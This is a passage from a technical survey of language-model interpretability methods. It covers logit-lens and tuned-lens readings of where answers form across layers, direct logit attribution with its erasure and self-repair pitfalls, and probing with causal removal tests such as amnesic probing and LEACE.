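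The same figures show that the choice between first and lasting lead can matter. The correct token ranks first at some layer for 47.0% of the tokens, but at the output for only 39.0%. In the remaining 8.0%, about one in six of those 47.0%, the correct token ranks first at an earlier layer but not at the output. Some of these early leads are probably luck, since a layer that often ranks a common word first will sometimes be right.

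The choice of lens also affects the layer at which an answer seems to form. In the same model, accuracy passes 10% at layer 2 with the tuned lens and at layer 6 with the logit lens.

A study should therefore report at least the first lead and the lasting lead, and name the lens. It should also give the spread over prompts, for instance as the median and quartiles, and the share of prompts on which the token never leads. When the model's confidence matters, it is useful to add a KL threshold, preferably with results for two or three thresholds.

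### The Hard Decision Layer

The strongest recent claim that answers form at a specific layer comes from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They argue that on multiple-choice questions a model settles its answer abruptly at one layer, and that this layer is a property of the model's architecture. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four data sets: CommonsenseQA (common sense), QASC (combining several facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). The procedure for each model and data set was:

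1. Sample 100 questions and cut each down to four options, labelled A to D.
2. Apply the logit lens at the position where the model is about to give the letter.
3. Keep only the logits of the four letters and rank them from 1 to 4 at every layer.
4. Average, over questions, the rank of the letter that the model ends up choosing.
5. Call the layer with the largest fall in this average the Hard Decision Layer.

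This is the largest-step criterion, applied to an average. On CommonsenseQA it gives:

| Model | Layers | Hard Decision Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer | Final accuracy | Share of the remaining fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 66% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 50% |
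| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 63% |

The last column is calculated from the average ranks in the paper. The chosen letter has rank 1 at the last layer by definition. In Qwen, its average rank fell from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25, a drop of 1.41 out of the 1.42 needed to reach rank 1.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the two middle accuracy columns show averages or single-layer accuracies. The caption of its main table describes them as averages over all layers before the Hard Decision Layer and over all layers from it onwards, but other tables list some of the same numbers as accuracies at two single layers. If they are averages, 0.63 isn't Llama's accuracy at layer 18 alone.

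Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also found that the layer stayed the same in Qwen and Llama when they used three or five options, or replaced the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals. Fine-tuning the two models on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per data set left the layer unchanged in seven of eight cases.

### Does the jump mark a decision?

Every curve that changes has a largest step, so the evidence for a decision layer is how much of the total change happens in that step. If the average rank fell evenly from 2.5 to 1 over 36 layers, noise would determine which layer had the largest drop. For Qwen, the change is abrupt, with 94% to 99% of it happening in one layer on all four data sets. For the other three models, the share ranges from 34% to 69%, so "decision layer" describes them less well.

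The printed formula also has a sign error. It maximises the current layer's average rank minus the previous layer's. Because a lower rank is better, this selects the layer where the eventual choice's rank worsens most. The text and the results both describe the largest fall in rank, so an implementation needs to reverse the sign.

It's also unclear whether the answer was missing before the jump or present but not visible through the logit lens. The study used neither a corrected lens nor a probe. Suppose that at layer 24 the lens adds 15, 10, 5 and 0 to the logits of A, B, C and D on every question, while the question's content adds 2 to the correct letter. The letters are then always ranked A, B, C, D. If correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, accuracy is 25% and the correct letter's average rank is 2.5, much like the measured values. If layer 25 cancels the constant part, accuracy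 jumps to 100% even though layer 25 did nothing to work out the answers.

One test that takes little compute is to subtract each letter's average logit over all questions at each layer, then rank the letters again. If accuracy at the earlier layers rises well above 25%, the jump in accuracy came at least partly from the removal of a letter bias shared across questions. A four-way linear probe on those layers would be a stronger test.

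Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal take the layer's stability across data sets as a sign that it reflects how models handle multiple-choice questions. The same stability would appear if layer 25 were where Qwen starts to represent letters in the form that the output layer uses. In that case, the layer would show when Qwen converts its answer to that form, not when it chooses the answer.

The layer is not always stable either. On SuperGPQA, Llama's layer moves from 18 to 23 and Granite's from 32 to 33. Fine-tuning moves Llama's layer back to 18. Llama's accuracy on that data set is 0.41 at layer 23 but 0.32 at the output. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so the drop could be noise.

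Accuracy can also rise substantially after the jump. When the options were labeled with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy was 0.57 at layer 25 and 0.77 at the end. In the standard format, Llama gained 17 points on CommonsenseQA after its jump. These later gains make it hard to accept the paper's suggestion that Llama could lose every layer after layer 18, or 43.75% of its layers, and still have competitive accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

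The paper also notes that the larger models reach the Hard Decision Layer earlier, at 56% of depth for the 8-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 2-billion one. But this pattern comes from four models, each from a different developer, and the models differ in much more than size.

### Evidence for gradual refinement

Gupta and colleagues got different results when they applied the tuned lens to four base models released between 2019 and 2024. In Pythia-6.9B, when the top token at the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens, it differed from the final prediction about 80% of the time. When it was a rarer token, it almost always differed.

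On multiple-choice questions, they describe two phases. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options come to rank above the rest of the vocabulary. In the second half, their order changes. On MMLU, an earlier version of MMLU-Pro, Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative", "positive" ranked higher on average until the last layer.

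This doesn't directly contradict the Hard Decision Layer, because the lenses, the models and the way ranks are computed all differ. Gupta and colleagues rank the options against every token, so their ranking can show the letters rising as a group before any one of them ranks first. A ranking among only four letters can't show that phase. It can also put a letter first when thousands of other tokens have higher logits.

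They checked the two phases with patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. While Pythia-6.9B answered an MMLU question, they replaced its activation at the answer position with one from the same layer of a run on the sentiment task. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers. The kind of answer therefore became fixed at that position partway through the network.

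They also tried to predict the changeover from the tuned lens, as the first layer at which the top tokens are exactly the valid options. This worked for three models but gave too late a layer for Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which wasn't an option, stayed among the top tokens for the sentiment task, and one of the letters sometimes appeared in lower case on MMLU. A criterion that requires an exact set of tokens can fail because of one unexpected synonym, and the Hard Decision Layer study lists the same weakness in its own method.

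Shinde (2026), in *Density Field State Space Models*, uses a similar method to find the layer at which an answer naming a capital city forms. The model is a heavily compressed version of Mamba-2, which has 48 layers and isn't a transformer. Shinde swapped the last token's state between prompts about two countries and looked for the layer at which the likelier of the two capitals changed. For all 45 pairs, this happened between layers 32 and 36. But the probabilities were only 0.001 to 0.01, so the result locates a change in preference between two words that the model was unlikely to produce.

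Gupta and colleagues also compared types of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, when the model's final choice was a determiner such as "the", that word first ranked top around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20. They conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers.

The result partly reflects the first-lead criterion. Early layers rank very common words first on most prompts, so when the final prediction is "the", the criterion gives an early layer even if the model has not yet processed the context. Gupta and colleagues report a similar pattern for the last time a token enters first place, but this measure has the same problem, because a default guess that turns out to be right may never lose first place. A better control is to measure how often the same word ranks first at that layer on prompts where it isn't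 the final prediction.

### The order in which top tokens settle

The first layer from which the top token keeps its lead until the output is called the saturation layer. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended this definition to lower ranks. The $k$-th saturation layer is the first one from which the token in position $k$ stays the same until the output. The researchers applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and found that the tokens tend to settle in order of rank, from the first to the fifth.

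They measured the tendency with a strict version of Kendall's $\tau$. For each token of text, it compares every pair of positions:

$$\tau_{\text{strict}} = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ counts the pairs that settle in the expected order, and $D$ counts those that settle in the reverse order or at the same layer. If positions 1 to 4 settle at layers 30, 35, 33 and 40, five of the six pairs are in order and $\tau_{\text{strict}}$ is 0.67. The average in GPT2-XL was 0.187, which is clearly higher than shuffled layers would give. But many pairs still settled in reverse order or at the same layer, and the coefficient was positive for only 67% of the tokens. The analysis left out every token whose top prediction settled after 85% of the model's depth, so it doesn't cover answers that form very late.

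Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of separate tasks, first choosing the top token, then the second, and that a kind of switch marks each transition. They think this challenges the idea that the model refines its prediction gradually.

In their own control, a GPT2-XL with random weights showed the same tendency, although more weakly (0.082), which makes a simpler explanation plausible. If logits are independent and roughly normal, the gap between the highest two is on average about twice the gap between the second and third, and three times the gap between the third and fourth. Small updates from later layers are then less likely to change which token ranks first than which tokens rank below it. This would produce some ordering without any switch, but I don't think we can assume it explains the whole effect in the trained model.

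They also tested the switch by intervention. They took the activation from a position where the top token had already settled and inserted it into the next layer at another position, where the model would have settled on the same token at least ten layers later. The token often settled at once. But the inserted activation already ranked that token first, and the later layers had kept it first at the original position, so it would be surprising if they usually dropped it at the new one.

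Ranks change only in whole steps, even when the logits change smoothly. Suppose the logit for Paris rises by 0.1 relative to the logit for London at every layer. At one layer, Paris goes from 0.05 behind to 0.05 ahead, and its rank jumps from 2 to 1. If these are the only two candidates, its probability has only moved from 0.49 to 0.51. A claim that an answer forms abruptly therefore needs a plot of the logit difference as well as the rank.

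Saturation can still help predict whether an answer is right. When GPT2-XL's top prediction was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% if it was still changing at the last layer. Some of this gap may come from easier contexts, where predictions settle earlier and are more often right.

### Correct answers that later layers lose

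A model can favor the correct answer at an intermediate layer but output a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, described a version of this in earlier language models. They gave the models prompts with either correct or incorrect worked examples. Both kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers, then diverged sharply at a "critical layer". After that layer, accuracy on prompts with incorrect examples kept falling, so stopping at an intermediate layer could give a more accurate answer than running the full model. Removing certain late attention heads, which copied false information from the examples, reduced the effect of the incorrect examples.

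*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a similar claim about counting letters, for example the number of p's in "apple". The models did little better than chance on 10,000 prompts split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". Yet linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy. Their accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

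The paper argues that the last layers suppress the correct count. Its main evidence is a logit-lens plot of the probability of the model's wrong answer minus the probability of the correct one. On about 100 prompts that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and its MLP widened it by about 8.

That doesn't show that the right count ever led. The plot includes only wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the end. The gap can also grow without any suppression. Suppose the lens gives the wrong count 0.02 and the right one 0.01 at a middle layer, and the final probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.30, but both counts have gained probability from other tokens, and the wrong one is still twice as likely as the right one. To support the claim, one would need to plot the rank of the right count among the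 three candidates, or the difference between their logits, at every layer.

The probe result is more convincing, but it concerns a different position. The word's last token can carry the right count even if that count never ranks first at the answer position. By the first-lead criterion at the answer position, the right answer may never have formed. A later section covers the difference between what a probe can recover and what the model can decode.

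Late suppression can also be what the user wants, as when the model obeys the instruction in Rana's forbidden-word prompts. A plot that tracked only the expected word would make it look as if the model had lost the answer. It helps to track competing tokens too, and to decide in advance which output counts as correct.

### From depth to position in a chain of thought

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the computation extends over many tokens as well as many layers. The same criteria then apply to token position instead of depth, and show how early in the text someone can decode the final answer. If a model first works towards 12 and later corrects itself to 17, the first lead and the lasting lead occur at different token positions.

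Suppose the model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17. The answer is 17." The logit lens should rank 17 first at the second equals sign, but only because 17 is the next token. Once 17 is in the text, a readout can also find it by copying. The informative readings come from before the answer first appears, and a good summary is how many tokens before that point the readout succeeds.

At positions before the final answer, a logit lens mostly shows the next token of the reasoning. To decode the final answer there, one can train a linear probe at each position with the final answer as the label, or cut the reasoning short, add "The answer is", and see what the model produces. The second method is easier, but it measures what the model can work out from that point, including any computation that the added words trigger. If a model gets 60% of problems right with no reasoning, 65% with half of it and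 90% with all of it, most of its correct answers at the halfway point needed no reasoning. The score with no reasoning is therefore an essential baseline, as is a probe on the last token of the question.

Position also needs its own control, as in the chain-of-thought patching study described earlier. Chains differ in length, so "halfway" may be 50 tokens into one answer and 500 into another. It helps to report both the fraction of the chain and the number of tokens.

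In a small test, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal applied the logit lens to Qwen3-4B as it wrote the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens of its answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. At all four points, the token the model was about to write settled at the top of the ranking around layer 25, as with multiple-choice questions, though less sharply. The other tokens in the top ten showed no clear pattern. Because the test tracked whichever token came next, it shows the layer at which that token forms, not the layer at which the final answer does. The result fits the conversion explanation of the Hard Decision Layer, since a layer that puts content into output form would matter for every token, not only for choosing between options.

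## Attributing the answer's logit to heads and MLPs

Direct logit attribution divides the answer's final logit among all the components that write to the residual stream. This helps identify which components put Paris in the lead by layer 18, which we can't tell from the layer alone. The method needs only a single run of the model and no training.

### Splitting a logit into terms

The last residual vector is the sum of the embedding, every head's output, every MLP's output and any bias vectors. Multiplying by $W_U$ is linear, so one could apply it to each vector separately and add up the results. The final normalisation complicates this. RMSNorm divides by a scale $s$, the root mean square of the whole sum, which depends on all the components together. The method therefore holds $s$ constant at the value it had in the run. If $W_U[v]$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$, and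 $c$ runs over the components, then

$$z_v = W_U[v]\cdot\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{h_L}{s}\Big) = \sum_c \frac{(\gamma\odot W_U[v])\cdot c}{s}$$

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives this for a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each term is the component's direct effect, which is how much the logit would fall if we removed that component's output and kept everything else, including $s$, the same.

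Suppose the embedding is (1, 2) and a single head adds (6, −1). The sum is (7, 1), so $s = 5$. If a token's row, already multiplied by the gain, is (2, 1), its logit is 3.0. The embedding contributes $4/5 = 0.8$ and the head contributes $11/5 = 2.2$. A common mistake is to normalise each component separately, which divides it by its own root mean square instead of $s$. Here that gives 2.53 and 2.56, which add up to 5.09 instead of 3.0.

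Multiplying the gain into the unembedding matrix once, which researchers call folding, simplifies the calculation. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean, and we can fold in that step by subtracting each row's average from the entries in that row of the new matrix. After folding, we only need to divide each vector by the scale before multiplying it by the matrix. The LayerNorm offset $\beta$ adds a constant $W_U[v]\cdot\beta$ to each logit, which needs its own term because it doesn't come from any head or MLP.

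The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Run the model and record, at the last position, the embedding, each head's output as it enters the stream, each MLP's output, and the scale $s$.
2. Choose the answer token and a competing token, called the foil. Subtract the foil's folded row from the answer's.
3. Take the dot product of each recorded vector with this difference, and divide by $s$.
4. Add up all the terms, including biases, and compare the total with the difference between the model's own two logits.

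The last step catches most coding errors. Rana ran the equivalent check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the totals disagree, the cause is usually a missing bias, a scale taken from the wrong vector, or a cap on the logits (the attribution applies to the logits before the cap). In models that normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, splitting that output by head also requires holding the normalisation's scale constant.

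### Why researchers attribute a difference

Attributing the Paris logit alone would assign 5 to a component that adds 5 to every token's logit, even though only differences between logits affect the predicted probabilities. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by centring the logits, or subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary.

The more common solution is to attribute the difference between two logits. Anything a component adds equally to both tokens cancels, and what remains has a simple meaning, because the softmax makes the difference equal to the log of the odds:

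$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 small assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have" as the next word after "A report about the Impressionists", a difference of 3.1 nats in log-probability. Attributing this difference to heads and MLPs isolates the choice of a singular verb from everything else that made a verb likely.

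The foil therefore determines what the attribution measures. A head that raises the logits of all capital cities by the same amount contributes nothing to Paris minus London, even if the model wouldn't name a city without it. Comparing Paris with "the" would detect that head. When it's unclear which comparison matters, the analysis is worth repeating with two or three foils.

### The running example

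The final probabilities of Paris and London are 0.80 and 0.15, so the difference to explain is $\ln(0.80/0.15) = 1.67$ nats. Suppose the attribution gives:

| Component | Contribution to Paris − London | Effect on the odds of Paris over London |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | 0.07 | × 1.07 |
| Head A | 1.30 | × 3.67 |
| Head B | −0.40 | × 0.67 |
| All MLPs | 0.70 | × 2.01 |
| Total | 1.67 | × 5.3 |

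Head A makes the largest contribution, head B favours London, and all the other heads contribute zero. The positive contributions alone add up to 124% of the total, so it is better to report contributions in nats than as percentages.

A single entry for "all MLPs" also doesn't show how much each MLP contributes. Two MLPs that contribute +3.0 and −2.3 would give the same total of 0.70 as 24 MLPs that each contribute about 0.03.

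### Running totals and the logit lens

Adding the terms up layer by layer gives a curve that resembles the logit lens. The running total at layer $\ell$ is the dot product of $h_\ell$ with the same difference of rows, divided by the final scale $s_L$. With RMSNorm, the lens computes the same dot product but divides it by that layer's own scale $s_\ell$:

$$\text{running total}_\ell = \frac{s_\ell}{s_L}\times \text{lens difference}_\ell$$

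Suppose head B is in layer 10 and head A in layer 20. With invented scales, the lens readings from the earlier example then correspond to these totals:

| Layers | Terms added | Running total | $s_\ell / s_L$ | Lens difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to 6 | Embedding 0.07, MLPs −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 7 to 12 | Head B −0.40, MLPs 0.02 | −0.38 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| 13 to 18 | MLPs 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
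| 19 to 24 | Head A 1.30, MLPs 0.19 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The two curves always have the same sign, so both show the same city leading, but the size of a change can differ between them. Between layers 12 and 18, the lens difference rises by 0.91, while the components in those layers contribute only 0.56 to the final output. The lens exaggerates early contributions because it divides by a smaller scale.

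The table also shows why the layer at which an answer first leads doesn't reliably identify the component responsible for it. Paris overtakes London by layer 18 because of the MLPs, but head A, which contributes most of the final margin, doesn't write anything until layer 20.

### Names in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known use of these ideas, studies GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The task is to finish sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural foil is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

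Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that affect the logits directly. They used path patching, an intervention that replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, while all the other heads keep their original outputs. Their version of a direct effect includes what reaches the logits through later MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out. Only a few of the model's 144 heads had a large effect:

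- Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from 0) raised the difference. Wang and colleagues call them name movers.
- Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. They are the negative name movers.

To study what the name movers do, Wang and colleagues then used a calculation close to direct logit attribution. They took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding row of a name, and compared it with how strongly the head attended to that name. They left out the final normalisation, after finding that approximating it was complicated and gave similar results. The correlation was above 0.81, so the more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. They also tested what each head would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average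 head. The negative heads write in the opposite direction to the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from making overly confident wrong predictions.

Attributing the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can't explain errors in which the model ranks a word that isn't a name above "Mary". "Mary" can have a higher logit than "John" in nearly every sentence and still rank below such a word, and in Wang and colleagues' data its average probability was just 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on the same task and model, probably because the two studies measure different things.

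### A forbidden word in Qwen2.5

Rana's 2026 study of forbidden words applies the method to a larger and more recent model, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dates from 2024. For prompts where the model would otherwise give the forbidden word at least 80% of the time, the last layer (layer 27, counting from 0) made these average contributions to that word's logit:

| Outcome | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
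| Model obeys (465 prompts) | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model disobeys (438 prompts) | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. Rana concludes that in failures the late MLPs push harder towards the forbidden word and attention pushes against it less.

The difference in attention is small, and the MLP figures are hard to interpret because Rana attributes only the forbidden word's logit, without comparing it to another token's. When the model obeys, the last layer still adds about 8.5 to that logit, yet the logit lens shows the word's probability falling over the last few layers. The last layer most likely raises the competing tokens by even more. If so, much of the +9.7 could be an increase that many tokens share, and the gap of 2.8 between the two groups might be partly shared as well. Attributing the difference in logit between the forbidden word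 and the model's best alternative on each prompt would settle this.

### Components that act through later layers

Direct logit attribution counts only a component's direct contribution to the logit. Suppose an MLP at the position of "France" retrieves the name Paris, and head A then copies it to the last position. The attribution assigns 1.30 to head A and exactly zero to the MLP. McGrath and colleagues point out that a component at an earlier position can have no direct effect, because its output must first pass through an attention head. The method also misses indirect effects at the last position, such as that of the head described earlier whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

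In GPT-2 small, an attribution would rank four heads low even though they largely decide which name the name movers copy. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. None of them has a large direct effect, but replacing their outputs with those from sentences in which the two people swap roles changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. The model then favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

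We can trace head A's contribution one step further back without an intervention. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, so head A's 1.30 also splits by position, perhaps into 1.20 from "France" and 0.10 from the other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues do this for all heads. They also account for how each position mixes several input tokens by the middle layers. In their illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, it contributes $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$.

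On test sentences with a known grammatical cue, these scores identified the cue more reliably than scores based on gradients or on deleting words. For the choice between "has" and "have", they identified "report", the singular subject. But the method treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show that head A read from "France" but not why it attended there. It would therefore still miss the S-inhibition heads.

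### Erasure

The second problem is that a later component can remove what an earlier one wrote. Both then get large terms of opposite sign, although together they have little effect on the output. The terms still add up to the answer's logit, but neither is a good measure of how its component affects the answer.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers. To track how much of a component's output $b$ remains in the stream $a$, they use the projection ratio:

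$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the early head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from what these six heads read, the ratio after layer 2 was 0.91, so the removal depended on the six heads reading that output.

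Janiak and colleagues measured this cancellation in 30 samples of training text, using the difference in logit between the model's top two predictions at each position. For every 1.0 that the early head seemed to contribute to that difference, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average.

Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts to show how misleading this can be. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top". The attribution assigns a sizeable part of this difference to the early head. But when they gave the head 300 unrelated texts as input, its contribution to the difference hardly changed. The head writes much the same vector whatever the text, and that vector happens to point towards "bottom". Four other heads with high attributions passed the same test, because their contributions changed sharply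 with unrelated input.

Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose unfavourable prompts by searching for tokens that line up with the head's output, and they studied only one head in one very small model. However, McGrath and colleagues saw signs of the same behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter model. Late MLPs often lowered the logit of the model's top token, and lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that had promoted that token.

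Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers, since a constant contribution will then help some answers and hurt others. In the running example, the simplest version is to also measure head A's contribution to Paris minus London on "The capital of Italy is". If head A contributes 1.25 there, only 0.05 of its original 1.30 is specific to France. If it contributes nothing, the 1.30 is much more likely to reflect the content of the prompt.

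### Self-repair

If head A contributes 1.30 to a logit difference of 1.67, removing it should lower the difference to 0.37. Suppose a researcher ablates the head by replacing its output with one from unrelated text, so that its direct effect drops to zero, but the difference falls only to 0.97. The drop is 0.70 rather than 1.30 because a later head, which contributed nothing before, now adds 0.60.

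Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta \mathrm{DE} = -0.70 - (-1.30) = 0.60$$

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by just 5%. Several other heads, which they call backup name movers, now contributed more to the right name's logit. The negative heads' contributions also became less negative, and head 10.7's became positive. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

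Dropout isn't a sufficient explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without it. They removed whole attention layers from this model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, removal reduced the logit by less than the attribution predicts, even though it can also break later components that depend on the layer. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from another attention layer contributing more, and part from late MLPs suppressing the top token less.

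Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text in several model families, and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. It could be negligible on one token but exceed the head's original direct effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. An average such as "70% restored" therefore can't correct the attribution for an individual prompt.

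Part of the repair involves no other component. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller scale $s'$ and enlarges everything that is left. If the other components don't change, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

The two-coordinate example from the start of the section shows this in an exaggerated form. Removing the head leaves (1, 2), whose scale is 1.58 instead of 5, so the logit falls from 3.0 to 2.53 rather than to 0.8. In a real model the change in scale is much smaller, but it multiplies the whole logit. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scale ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of what the attribution predicts. Rescaling affects a logit difference less, because the ratio multiplies only the difference. With the same ratio, the first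 term would add back 0.03 to Paris minus London, so rescaling couldn't account for a repair of 0.60.

Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at roughly 30%, but they describe the figure in two ways. They list it in their findings as a share of the self-repair, and they measure it as a share of the head's direct effect. For head A, that would be either 0.18 or 0.39. They treat the number as a rough indication. Setting a head's output to zero changes the scale most, and they suggest avoiding that or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation.

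The rest of the repair has two possible causes. To tell them apart, one can repeat the attribution on the ablated run, with the original scale, and compare each component's contribution before and after, as McGrath and colleagues did. If a later head's contribution goes from 0 to 0.60, that head is a backup, and head A did supply 1.30 in the normal run. If a later MLP's contribution instead goes from −0.60 to 0, the MLP had been erasing part of head A's output, so head A's net contribution in the normal run was only 0.70 and the attribution overstated it.

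When an attention head is ablated, the last MLP layer can make up for part of the head's lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this repair to small groups of neurons that had been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, a 2023 model, the single most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt, so they are hard to list in advance.

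In a reported test on GPT-2 small, the backup heads were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and they began to copy names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that in a normal run the earlier heads act on it and remove it before the backups can respond. If so, an attribution of zero shows only that a backup head adds nothing to the answer's logit on this prompt, and the head may still be able to copy names.

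## Testing whether the model uses what a readout finds

A probe can recover information that a model doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), using sentence encoders that predate current language models. They trained the encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every example had the same value for a property such as verb tense. Knowing the tense couldn't help with that task, but probes still recovered it from the trained encoders. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings rather than from training on the task. In synthetic data, probes could even recover a property that varied at random.

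To test whether a model uses the information a readout finds, researchers must intervene, either by removing the information from a layer or by copying the activation into a different run of the model.

### Removing a label from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced a removal test in *Amnesic Probing*. For one layer, it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe for the label and delete its directions from the activations.
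2. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.
3. Run the model with all the collected directions deleted at that layer, and measure how much its output changes.
4. Repeat step 3 with the same number of random directions.

If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the collected directions, the deletion is $h' = h - BB^\top h$. The random directions are a control, because deleting any 50 directions may damage the model. Only damage beyond the control's is evidence that the model uses the label. Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the deletion hurt the model's predictions.

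The repeated fitting and deleting in the first two steps, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), often deletes more than it needs to. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave an exact alternative in *LEACE*. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from the activations if every class has the same mean activation. LEACE makes the class means equal while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Pagani and colleagues, who used it on their time-series model, describe the solution as whitening, projecting and then reversing the whitening:

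1. Subtract the mean activation $\mu$ and multiply by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Every direction now has a variance of 1.
2. Find the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label. With $K$ classes there are at most $K-1$.
3. Delete those directions.
4. Reverse the whitening and add the mean back.

If $P$ is the projection onto the directions from step 2, the whole operation is

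$$h' = h - W^{-1} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Mean projection is a simpler method that removes the differences between the class means without whitening the activations first. It also makes the means equal but usually moves the activations further.

The four true and false statements used to compare logistic regression with the difference in means show how these methods differ. Truth lay along $(1, 0)$ and topic along $(1, 1)$, and logistic regression separated true from false statements along $(1, -1)$.

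| Statement | Original | Logistic direction deleted | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, topic A | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| True, topic B | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| False, topic A | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| False, topic B | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

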